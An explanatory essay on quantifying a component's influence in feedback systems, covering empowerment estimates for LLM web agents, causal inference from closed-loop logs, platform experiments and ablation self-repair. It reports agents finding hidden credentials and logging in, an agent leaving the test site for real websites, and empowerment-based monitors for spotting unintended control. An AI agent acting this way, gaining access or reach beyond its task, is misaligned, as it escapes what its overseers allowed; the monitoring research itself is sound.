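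Effective empowerment measures an agent's influence under its actual policy, not the largest influence it could have, so it is zero for the unused override. It is also zero for an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, however much that action affects the outcome. Similarly, a perfect thermostat has zero transfer entropy because the state already determines its action. In Song and colleagues' experiments, actions vary because the agents pursue many different goals and language models generate words partly at random.

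The estimator has to cope with text, in which "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains small neural networks on a matching task. From a description of the present, the networks have to pick out what really happened later from a batch that also contains moments from other runs. They learn to do this both with and without information about the agent's action. The difference between the two scores approximates

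log [P(future | present, action) / P(future | present)],

and its average over the recordings is the estimate. The approximation is exact only with perfect training and an unlimited number of wrong candidates to choose from. In practice some bias remains, and estimates can be negative although true mutual information cannot.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text games in which they could calculate the right answer by counting. In the first, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes. In the second, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods. Estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values (1 would mean the same order). On the grid, an agent confined to two squares by boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. When a language model reworded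 the descriptions, the typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

They also compared effective empowerment with the theoretical maximum. With more boxes or disks, the agents achieved a smaller fraction of that maximum and won less often. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves stayed the same, so the maximum did too, and the drop came from the agents using their options less well.

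Song and colleagues' main hypothesis is that effective empowerment indicates general ability, which would let evaluators compare agents without writing tasks for them. They tested it in WebArena, which contains realistic copies of websites, with agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all released in 2025 or earlier. They measured success by a reward that was lower for slower solutions. On three of the four sites (a code-hosting service, a copy of Reddit and a shop's administration pages), empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, the shop itself, there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

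Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16 at most, but with 16 pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation as large as 0.39 more than one time in ten. Some estimates clearly did not match task performance. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5 of 106, yet o3's estimated empowerment was slightly lower (0.39 bits against 0.42). Qwen2.5-32B did badly there but had a fairly high estimate because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for external pages such as the real Reddit. The estimate included this influence over where it went, even though it did not help with the task.

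A second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents serve customers by calling software tools. In its airline tasks, EELMA estimated the influence of three sizes of Qwen2.5 at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. In its retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

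In the experiment most relevant to oversight, Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them itself. An agent built on GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average and entering invalid ones scored −0.09, although the site gave no reward for logging in. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

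They suggest that a monitor could use such peaks to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without anyone listing those moments in advance. This would help in a search for unintended control. A practical monitor would also need to raise few false alarms during ordinary work, which comparing valid and invalid logins does not test.

### Influence when later choices are still open

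The effect of changing one thing often depends on what someone can do next. Suppose hot water reaches the room only if two valves are open, and both are almost always closed. Opening the first achieves nothing by itself, so a search over single actions would find no effect. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, propose a measure that takes later choices into account. The influence power of a variable is

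(best chance of success after setting the variable) − (average best chance of success after leaving it alone and observing it).

"Best" assumes that the decision-maker acts optimally at every later opportunity and may leave later variables alone. The result lies between −1 and 1. For the first valve it is close to 1, because whoever opens it can then open the second.

A variable can affect the outcome and still have zero influence power. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, X affects Z and Z affects the outcome, and each step transmits its signal correctly 90% of the time. Changing X shifts the chance of success from 18% to 82%. But a decision-maker who can set Z directly succeeds 90% of the time whatever X is, so changing X as well does not improve the chance of success.

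A variable can also have influence power without affecting the outcome directly. In another example, half of a group of patients have an allergy. A drug cures everyone who isn't allergic and nobody who is, and 40% of patients recover without it. A skin test detects 90% of allergies and never gives a false alarm. The test has no effect on health, but a doctor who uses it can withhold the drug from the patients who react. The chance of recovery then works out as follows:

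| Policy | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the test, and everyone gets the drug | 50% |
| One patient in ten takes the test, as usual | 51.8% |
| Everyone takes the test | 68% |

The influence power of the test is 0.68 − 0.518 = 0.162. If the doctor already knows who is allergic, it is zero.

Influence power is negative when every change to the component does harm. Suppose half of all nights are cold and half are warm, and an operator reads a sensor to choose the right heater setting. If she leaves the sensor alone, she always succeeds. If she forces it to show a fixed value, its reading no longer depends on the weather, and she succeeds half the time. The sensor's influence power is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

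An auditor could count a harmful outcome as "success" to measure how much a component could raise the chance of harm by acting well in advance. This requires probabilities for every stage of the process and every action on the list. The result depends on the decision-maker as well as the variable. If she loses access to the second valve, the first valve's influence power falls almost to zero, even though the first valve itself has not changed.

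### Wide action sets and failed searches

If the list of actions is long enough, almost every component looks powerful. A cleaner can unplug the heater, so her maximum effect on the temperature is as large as that of the supervisor who has the authority to order it turned off. Similarly, if the list includes every command a computer accepts, two AI agents with the same access to that computer have the same maximum effect, even if one of them could never work out which commands to use. The maximum effect then measures only their access.

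Each measure restricts the list of actions differently. In Hardt and colleagues' models, participants' budgets and the need to avoid losses limit what a company can achieve. The output-to-output gain excludes attacks that leave too large a trace. Effective empowerment is the most restrictive, because it includes only what the agent does in practice and so misses powers the agent never uses. An analyst could also restrict the list to actions within a component's formal authority, but this would exclude the unauthorised actions that a security team worries about most. It often helps to calculate the maximum for several lists, such as permitted actions, actions the component has taken before and everything physically possible. A large gap between the maximums for permitted and physically possible actions is worth reporting, because it shows that the component could have a much larger effect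 by exceeding its permissions.

Conversely, a search can miss the action with the largest effect. Suppose the override has a four-digit code, and a tester tries 1,000 of the 10,000 possibilities, which gives her a 10% chance of finding it. If she doesn't find it, the largest effect she has observed is zero, although the true maximum on a mild night is still 3 degrees.

Song and colleagues' login experiment shows that the result can depend heavily on which agent does the searching. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in three times out of four, but GPT-4o without memory failed on all 20 attempts and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. An evaluator who had tried only the two failing agents might have concluded that the administration pages were out of reach. More capable models would presumably find other routes, so a lower bound established with one model may be far too low for its successor.

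Tests therefore give lower bounds, and upper bounds must come from something that limits every action. This could be a physical limit, the most that participants would pay to comply, or a set of equations that the analyst can solve exactly. One trial on a cold night would show that the override can warm the room by at least 1 degree, and the second heater's rating shows that it can't add more than 5. The maximum on a mild night, 3 degrees, lies between them. If the gap is too wide to be useful, the analyst can test the override in milder weather to raise the lower bound, or fit a weaker heater to reduce the upper one. An upper bound like this covers only the equipment it refers to, so the second heater's rating doesn't limit the effect of a third heater plugged in next to the sensor.

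## Estimating influence in a running system

Most of the calculations so far used known equations, but for a running system the analyst may have only a log of what each part did. Estimating a component's influence from how the outcome varied with its output can give the wrong answer, even the wrong sign. In the heated room, the heater gives the most heat on the coldest nights, so a line fitted to the log shows −0.25 degrees for each degree of warmth from the heater, although the true effect is +1. The rearranged equation y = −u/4 has the same fault.

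### Causes without correlations

Economists call a version of this problem Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman. In a retelling by the economist Nick Rowe, quoted in The American Prospect, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches someone drive along a hilly road. She sees the accelerator pedal move up and down and the car climb and descend, but a skilled driver keeps the speed almost constant. The speed looks unrelated to both the pedal and the slope, so she might conclude that neither affects it.

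In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) measured such correlations in simulated control systems. His simplest controller responds only to accumulated past error. He applied a disturbance that varied slowly compared with the controller's response, and recorded data every millisecond for 1,000 seconds.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and outcome | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
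| Disturbance and outcome | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No, only through the outcome | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct link. The controller worked well, keeping the outcome's spread to about 1/23 of the disturbance's spread.

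The correlation between output and outcome stays near zero however the controller is tuned. This controller's output changes at a rate proportional to the error, so the question is whether a quantity x correlates with its own rate of change. Between times a and b, the average of x multiplied by its rate of change is

(x(b)² − x(a)²) / 2(b − a).

If x stays within fixed limits, so does the numerator of this fraction, while the denominator grows with the length of the record. The correlation therefore tends towards zero as the record gets longer.

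Recording more variables may not help much either. Kennaway split the disturbance into a part the analyst measures, with 90% of the variance, and a part she doesn't. The outcome is exactly the sum of the controller's output and the whole disturbance, but the sum of the output and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the outcome. The correlation was this low because the unmeasured part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, was about seven times as large as the variation the controller had left in the outcome.

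These results matter because many methods for discovering causes from data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causally connected variables are also correlated. The usual defence is that a cause could fail to produce a correlation only if several effects cancelled exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Kennaway replies that control systems exist to destroy such correlations, so their absence is not a coincidence, and changing the systems' settings doesn't bring the correlations back.

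Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that self-regulating systems are everywhere and violate faithfulness, but denies that this undermines causal inference. A brief extra load on a governed steam engine changes the engine's speed at first, but is uncorrelated with the speed a hundred steps later, after the governor has had time to correct it. In his view, the load affects the speed on the short time scale but not on the long one, and a model of either time scale is sound if people use it only for that time scale.

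This is a good defence of existing models, but it is less useful to an analyst who has a log and wants to discover how much one component controls the outcome. Kennaway points out that for some discovery methods, the recommended interval between readings is long enough for short-lived effects to die away, although those effects may be the only evidence of the causal link.

A correlation can also vanish without any controller. *When Dependence Disappears*, an unsigned preprint, gives the example of predators whose effect on the growth of their prey changes sign between two phases of an ecological cycle. Over the whole cycle, predator numbers and prey growth can look almost independent. A year-long log of a heat pump that warms a house in winter and cools it in summer would have the same problem. The analyst can easily solve it there by separating the seasons, but the preprint focuses more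 on systems whose changing state nobody has recorded.

### What closed-loop records can reveal

Frequent readings are not always enough. In the stepped version of the heated room, the next temperature is 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1d. If the dial stays constant, u is always −4y, so the temperatures in the log follow a simpler rule:

next y = 0.5y + 0.1d.

If the weather at each step is independent of earlier weather, the analyst can estimate the 0.5 accurately, but she can't tell how much of it comes from the room and how much from the heater. The log would be exactly the same if the room were draughtier, keeping only 0.5 of its deviation from one step to the next, and the heater vented all its warmth outdoors. Collecting more of the same data would never distinguish these two cases.

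To separate them, something from outside has to vary the heater's output at a given temperature. The dial does this if the occupant turns it for reasons unrelated to the weather. Løvland, Grimstad and Imsland (2022), in *Adjustment formulas for learning causal steady-state models from closed-loop operational data*, show how to use such variation in records of settled states:

p(y | do(u)) = ∫ p(y | u, w) p(w) dw.

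Here w is the disturbance, and do(u) means that someone sets the input u from outside. To apply the formula, the analyst compares only occasions with the same disturbance, then averages the results, weighting each by how often its disturbance occurs.

This is a standard correction for a common cause, but it normally requires a causal graph without loops. Løvland and colleagues justify using it here by imagining a different controller that measures the disturbance directly and ignores the outcome. The correction applies to that controller because the arrangement has no loop. Once the system has settled, the imaginary controller and the real one would produce identical records, and setting the input from outside would disconnect either of them. The correction therefore gives the right answer for the real controller too.

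In the heated-room example, suppose the weather has a spread of 4 degrees, and the occupant turns the dial by r degrees independently of the weather. Then y = 0.2d + 0.8r and u = 0.8r − 0.8d. The table shows the effect an analyst would estimate for one degree of the heater's warmth.

| Spread of dial settings (degrees) | Using all nights together | Comparing nights with the same weather |
|---|---|---|
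| 0 | −0.25 | No estimate possible |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 |

Comparing cases with the same weather gives the right answer whenever the dial moves at all. The zero in the third row is a coincidence of these particular spreads, unlike the near-zero correlation for Kennaway's controller.

The correction depends heavily on how complete the weather record is. If the recorded weather accounts for 90% of the variance in d and the dial has a spread of 0.5 degrees, the adjusted estimate is −0.08, which still has the wrong sign. This is because the thermostat also responds to the unrecorded weather, and those responses are large enough to outweigh the evidence from the dial.

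Løvland and colleagues estimate an unmeasured disturbance together with the input's effect. They tested this on a simulated system in which raising the input raises the output. When a feedback controller was running, a line fitted to the records sloped downward, and estimating the disturbance too removed much of that bias but not all. However, the equation they print for this step does not have a unique solution, because for any assumed effect of the input, some series of disturbances would reproduce the records exactly. To get a single answer, an analyst needs other information, such as how large the disturbances could plausibly be.

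Løvland and colleagues also assume that the controller follows the same rule throughout. The controller can be a person who glances at a reading and adjusts the input once, as long as she does so consistently. A person who learns or grows tired would not qualify. Løvland and colleagues leave noisy measurements and controllers that respond to accumulated error, such as Kennaway's, for later work.

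### Influence in one situation

An average over a whole log can also obscure influence that exists only at certain moments. A robot arm, for example, can move an object on a table only when the object is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define causal action influence separately for each situation s:

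C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s).

This is the mutual information between the arm's action, A, and the object's next state, S′, given the current state of the whole system, s. Seitzer and colleagues calculate it for actions drawn uniformly at random, so the score reflects what the arm could do in that situation, not what it usually does. The score cannot exceed the arm's one-step empowerment, which uses the distribution of actions that maximizes the mutual information. An arm beside an object but moving away from it still has a positive score, because another action would have moved the object.

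Causal action influence is estimated by training a neural network to predict the object's next state from the present state and the action, then comparing its predictions for many random actions. In tests on a simulated arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the method gave a higher score to a moment when the arm could affect the object than to one when it couldn't 97% of the time. The figure was 79% for checking whether the arm was touching something and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, for an earlier method based on the internal weights of a neural network. The correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step, so the 97% is approximate.

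The method requires records of the full state, because an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the object would look like influence. The policy that supplies the actions must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation, and the actions used for scoring must also occur in the training data. Seitzer and colleagues also assume that the next state has a normal distribution for any given action.

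A thermostat's log fails the condition on actions because it contains only one heater output for each temperature, so it provides no evidence about what any other output would have done. If the thermostat sometimes set its output at random, the method could distinguish a heater that warms the room from one that vents outdoors.

### Four ways to intervene

When records are not enough, the analyst has to change something in the system. The table lists four ways to do this for the heated room, from mildest to most drastic. In the last two rows, the weather has a spread of 1 degree.

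| Intervention | What the analyst does | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a small signal | Adds random pushes to the heater's output while the thermostat keeps working | The room moves 0.2 degrees per degree of push |
| Randomise actions | Sometimes sets the heater's output at random and holds it until the room settles | The room moves 1 degree per degree of output |
| Replace the component | Fixes the heater at its average output | The spread of temperatures rises from 0.2 to 1 degree |
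| Freeze it in a simulator | Repeats a simulated night with slightly different weather and the same heater output | The weather has five times as much effect as with the heater free |

Small signals disturb the system least. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses one as an "instrumental variable", meaning a source of variation that is independent of the disturbances and affects the outcome only through the input. Suppose the analyst adds a push c to the heater's output, so that u = −4y + c. Solving the equations gives

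y = 0.2d + 0.2c and u = 0.2c − 0.8d.

One degree of push therefore raises both the room temperature and the heater's total output by 0.2 degrees. Dividing the change in temperature by the change in output gives 1, the effect of the heater's output on the room temperature, which the analyst couldn't estimate from the log alone. She doesn't need a weather record because she chose the pushes without regard to the weather.

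When readings follow each other quickly, earlier pushes return through the loop and affect the controller's later corrections. The method allows for this by assuming that the controller responds only to past readings, so a push can't influence a correction made at the same moment or earlier. A tight loop poses a more practical difficulty because the effect of each push is too small to measure easily. With a loop gain of 99, a one-degree push changes both the temperature and the heater's total output by only 0.01 degrees.

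Software companies can do the same with predictions. If a website predicts that a video will be popular, it may show the video to more people and so make the prediction come true. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) defines feedback as the difference between the prediction a system made and the one it would have made without feedback. To estimate it, the engineers add random noise to the predictions and measure how much later predictions change with the noise. The analysis assumes that only the latest prediction matters, so its estimate would be wrong for a system in which older predictions have separate effects.

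Disturbing a system can also reveal an unknown controller. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, from the work of William Powers. The investigator disturbs something that should affect a variable. If the variable barely moves, she looks for whatever changed to oppose the disturbance. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the furnace run less, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed only the furnace's response might look for a candle detector, but the thermostat senses only its own temperature. The test works only if the controller is strong and fast enough to counter the disturbance.

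Randomised actions give clearer evidence, because they break the link from the temperature to the heater. But comparing group averages can still mislead when a treatment depends on earlier outcomes. *Nonparametric causal inference for optogenetics* (2024) covers experiments in which researchers stimulate brain cells with light, sometimes in response to the subject's behaviour. Its appendix constructs a case in which stimulation has real effects but the treated and control groups have identical average outcomes. The stimulation changes the behaviour, the behaviour changes the later stimulation, and the effects cancel. In other cases the same feedback would exaggerate an effect. The paper proposes estimating the effects of particular sequences of stimulation, instead of comparing only group averages.

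Replacing a component shows how the system performs without its responses, but on a cold night this could leave the occupants in a very cold room. Holding the outcome fixed would be no better, because the thermostat would have nothing to correct. Kennaway adds that an experimenter who tries this and fails to overpower the controller only introduces another disturbance.

Freezing, as in the definition of Op, requires two runs that differ only in a slight change to the disturbance. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real night. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) use a simulator for a related purpose, to choose which layer of a neural network to adjust when a spacecraft develops a fault. The network helps point the spacecraft using four spinning wheels. They add small random changes to one layer at a time, simulate faults that were not in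 the network's training, and score each layer by the average change in the pointing error. In flight, the spacecraft adjusts the layer with the lowest score.

This average can be small even when the influence is large, because the random changes are as likely to be positive as negative and their effects can cancel. In the heated room with d = −10, lowering the loop gain from 4 to 3 increases the error from 2 degrees to 2.5, and raising it to 5 reduces the error to 1.67. The average change is only 0.08 degrees, although each change in gain moved the temperature by at least 0.3 degrees. To measure how much a layer matters, an analyst could average the absolute changes instead, which gives 0.42 degrees.

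A simulator also needs the right equations. The ordinary room and the draughty room both fit the thermostat's log, so a simulator of either would accurately reproduce normal operation. But freezing the heater increases the weather's effect fivefold in the first simulator and changes nothing in the second. Before trusting either result, the analyst would need at least one real intervention, such as a series of small pushes, to find out which room she has.

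### How many readings an experiment needs

A good controller makes experiments slow because it shrinks the effect under study. Suppose the analyst compares readings with and without a 1-degree push at the heater, which shifts the room temperature by 0.2 degrees, and the temperature readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The standard formula for the number of independent readings in each arm of the experiment is

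n = 2 × 2.802² × (noise ÷ shift)²,

where 2.802 is the sum of 1.960, for the false-alarm rate, and 0.842, for the power. With a noise of 1 and a shift of 0.2, n is 393.

Successive readings of a room's temperature are rarely independent, since a room that is warm now will probably still be warm in a minute. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades by the same factor at each further step, the analyst needs (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times as many readings to get the same precision as with independent ones.

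| Experiment | Shift (degrees) | Noise (degrees) | Readings per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-degree push, independent readings | 0.2 | 1 | 393 |
| 1-degree push, readings correlated at 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | About 7,500 |
| 2-degree push, independent readings | 0.4 | 1 | 99 |
| 1-degree push with the controller frozen, noise from the analyst's thermometer | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 1-degree push with the controller frozen, noise from the weather | 1 | 5 | 393 |

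Freezing the thermostat lets the push have its full effect, which is five times larger. This reduces the number of readings the analyst needs from 393 to 16, but only if the noise comes from her own thermometer. If the noise comes from the weather, the thermostat was suppressing it too, so freezing the thermostat also makes the noise five times larger, and she still needs 393 readings.

A better way to save time is to double the push, which cuts the number of readings needed to a quarter, provided the heater has the capacity and the occupants don't object. She can also record the weather and subtract its predicted effect. If the record accounts for 90% of the noise variance, she needs only about 40 independent readings per arm. Gaps in the record don't bias this estimate, because the random pushes are unrelated to the weather she missed. The same incomplete record gave the wrong sign when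 she tried to estimate the heater's effect from the ordinary log.

She could also switch the push on and off often, so that slow changes in the weather affect the on and off periods equally. But the temperature responds gradually. One step after the push begins, it has moved by only 0.1 degrees, half of the eventual shift.

Small experiments are especially likely to fail to detect a component's influence inside a well-controlled system. With 50 independent readings per arm, the analyst would miss the 0.2-degree shift about five times out of six. An analyst who reports "no effect" should therefore also state how small an effect the test could have detected.

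### Experiments on search engines and social media

Online platforms are feedback loops in which an algorithm and its users respond to each other. Researchers outside the companies can't change the algorithm, but several teams have found ways to change what it delivers or who responds to it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. This question was central to a European competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping-comparison service. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The team built a browser extension called Powermeter, which chose an arrangement of the results page at random for each search and applied it before the user saw the page. They then compared how often people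 clicked on the same result under different arrangements. More than 80 people used the extension over five months and made about 57,000 searches.

On Google, moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction averaged 66% across the searches for which Google would normally show such items. The effect of position was larger on Bing, but the estimate is less certain because participants made few searches there.

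These percentages are relative to the result's usual clicks, whereas performative power is measured in absolute clicks. If a result normally received 40 clicks per 100 searches (an illustrative figure), a 42% reduction would be a loss of about 17 clicks per 100 searches. This would be a lower bound on Google's power over clicks on that result.

Choosing the arrangement separately for each search means that differences between users can't explain the result. Eighty people are still a small sample of Google's users, and altering pages for so few left the rest of the loop almost untouched. If Google demoted a website permanently, users might learn to look further down the page, which would weaken the effect. A ranking algorithm that learns from clicks might instead demote the website further. Powermeter measured only the immediate effect, so it can't show which of these would happen.

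On YouTube, the main difficulty is separating the effect of recommendations from that of the viewer's own taste, since each shapes the other. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) replaced viewers with bots that copied the viewing histories of real people, so that YouTube would recommend videos to the bots as it would to those people. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while "counterfactual" bots switched to following the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan material than the people they had copied, and the difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan material.

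The experiment therefore suggests that viewers' own choices, more than the recommendations, accounted for heavy partisan viewing. It does not show what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything, because their real histories included videos that earlier recommendations had led them to. Any effect of those recommendations on their tastes would count as the viewer's choice. The method also can't detect an effect on what people believe, because a bot has no opinions to change.

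Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, changed the feed while keeping real users in the loop. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days with a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts up for some participants and down for others. Moving the posts up made participants feel about 2 points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving them down made participants feel about 2 points warmer.

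This measures the effect that a particular change to the ranking can have, not the effect X's own algorithm had. To estimate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have had to compare the usual feed with a specified alternative, such as a chronological feed. Ten days is also too short to tell whether the shift would grow, fade or change what people post, and therefore what others see in their feeds.

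## Dividing influence among interacting components

An experiment on one component measures that component's effect, but the people who run a system with several controllers often want to know how much of the outcome each one accounts for. Suppose the heated room's loop gain of 4 comes from two thermostats, each with its own heater. Thermostat A has a gain of 3 and thermostat B has a gain of 1, so

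u = −3y − y = −4y,

and the room still settles at y = 0.2d. Together they remove 1.61 nats of the weather's effect, as measured by Op (the logarithm of how much a component's responses shrink a disturbance). There are at least four sensible ways to work out A's share, and they give four different answers.

| Rule | Thermostat A | Thermostat B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each alone | 1.39 nats | 0.69 nats | 67% |
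| Shapley share | 1.15 nats | 0.46 nats | 72% |
| Compare gains | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Freeze each in turn | 0.92 nats | 0.22 nats | 80% |

Running A alone leaves a quarter of the disturbance, and running B alone leaves half. These are the figures to use if the owner can afford only one thermostat. On a logarithmic scale, the two reductions add up to 2.08 nats, more than the pair achieves together, because each thermostat shrinks the deviation that the other responds to.

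Freezing thermostat A while B keeps responding raises the room's sensitivity to the weather from 0.2 to 0.5, and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. Freezing B instead raises it only to 0.25, and ln(0.25/0.2) = 0.22. These figures measure what the room would lose if one thermostat stopped responding, which is useful to a maintenance engineer. They add up to only 1.14 nats because each thermostat does more when the other is frozen.

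The gains show each heater's share of the heat supplied. On the cold night with d = −10, A's heater adds 6 of the 8 degrees of extra warmth and B's adds 2, so 75% is the right figure for A's share of the extra heating bill.

The Shapley share comes from a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley. A removes 1.39 nats if it joins the system first and 0.92 if it joins second, which averages 1.15. B removes 0.69 or 0.22, which averages 0.46, and the two averages add up to exactly 1.61. For n components, the contribution of component j is

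φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of components that leaves out j. The term v(S) is what the components in S achieve with the others frozen, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list four properties that only this rule satisfies together:

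- The contributions add up to the total.
- A component that contributes nothing gets zero.
- Components that contribute equally get equal amounts.
- A component's amount depends only on what it adds to each set of the others, and never falls when those additions rise.

The Shapley share is suited to dividing up a whole total, such as a shared cost. It does not predict the effect of removing components, because it averages over the orders in which components could join, and no single experiment corresponds to that average.

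The rule also gives a unique division only after the analyst has chosen what v measures. If she measures the cold night's recovery in degrees instead of nats, A alone warms the room by 7.5 degrees, and adding A to B warms it by 3. A's Shapley contribution is then 5.25 of the 8 degrees, or 66% instead of 72%. Also in degrees, running each thermostat alone would give A a 60% share, and freezing each in turn would give it 86%. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because the formula needs a value for every set of components. Ten components have 1,024 sets and thirty have more than a billion.

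### Controllers outside the loop

Suppose we replace the two thermostats with two controllers that read an outdoor thermometer and ignore the room's temperature. The stronger one cancels 50% of the weather disturbance and the weaker cancels 30%, so y = d − 0.5d − 0.3d = 0.2d. The room's temperature and the total heat are the same as before in any weather, but the separate values have changed.

| Controllers | Test | Stronger one | Weaker one | Sum | Both together |
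|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermostats | Run alone | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Two thermostats | Freeze in turn | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Two outdoor sensors | Run alone | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Two outdoor sensors | Freeze in turn | 1.25 | 0.92 | 2.17 | 1.61 |

With outdoor sensors, freezing one controller does not change what the other does. The freezing values exceed the joint value, whereas for the thermostats they fell short of it, so freezing does not always understate influence.

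The excess comes entirely from the logarithm. On the cold night, the stronger controller adds 5 degrees and the weaker adds 3, whichever one the analyst tests first, for the full total of 8. But in nats, 3 degrees count for more when they reduce a deviation from 5 degrees to 2 than when they reduce it from 10 to 7. The outdoor controllers therefore interact in nats but not in degrees, while the thermostats interact on both scales.

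### Backups and self-repair

One-at-a-time tests fail when a component has a perfect backup. Suppose a thermostat with a gain of 4 has an identical backup that takes over whenever the main one stops responding. If the analyst freezes the main thermostat, the backup keeps the room behaving as before. If she freezes the backup, nothing changes because it was idle. Each therefore has an Op of zero, although freezing both would let the whole disturbance through. The Shapley rule gives each of them half of the 1.61 nats, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and whichever is added first contributes the full amount.

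When researchers disable part of a language model to find out what it does, later parts often make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named one form of self-repair, includes a two-line model of why the result is hard to interpret. In the model, an output y is the sum of a signal x and a later part's response f. If f supplies the signal whenever x is missing, disabling x doesn't change y. Disabling x also doesn't change y if f always equals −x, because f was already cancelling the signal. An experimenter who looks only at the change in y therefore can't distinguish repair from cancellation.

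The best-known example involves attention heads, the units that move information between words, in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three heads normally contribute most to writing her name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

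Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model, as the twin thermostat illustrates. Their method, CoAx, therefore measures the damage from disabling each candidate head, first with the main heads working and then with them disabled, and ranks candidates by the increase. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that tested only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the main heads, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much the model was disrupted.

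They also disabled the main heads while freezing the backups that CoAx had found at their usual outputs. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply, which is good evidence that the backups' responses had been preserving it. However, the analyst must first specify which parts CoAx should disable. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 possible sets of three, so trying them all would take a lot of computation even in this small model.

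Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensating parts respond all the time, as a thermostat does, rather than lying dormant as backups. For example, thermostat B normally adds 2 degrees on the cold night. If A's heater sticks at its usual output, the room gets colder and B adds 5. An observer who compared only these two cases might think B had taken over as a backup, although it had followed the same rule throughout.

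To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to label true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and then reversed it, measuring the contributions of 81 later parts. If a part switched on only when the signal failed, its contribution would have stayed level and then jumped.

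The contributions of 68 of the 81 parts changed roughly linearly with the strength of the signal; 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each part's range. The pattern held only up to a full reversal, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might have fitted equally well. They had also selected the parts for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not apply elsewhere.

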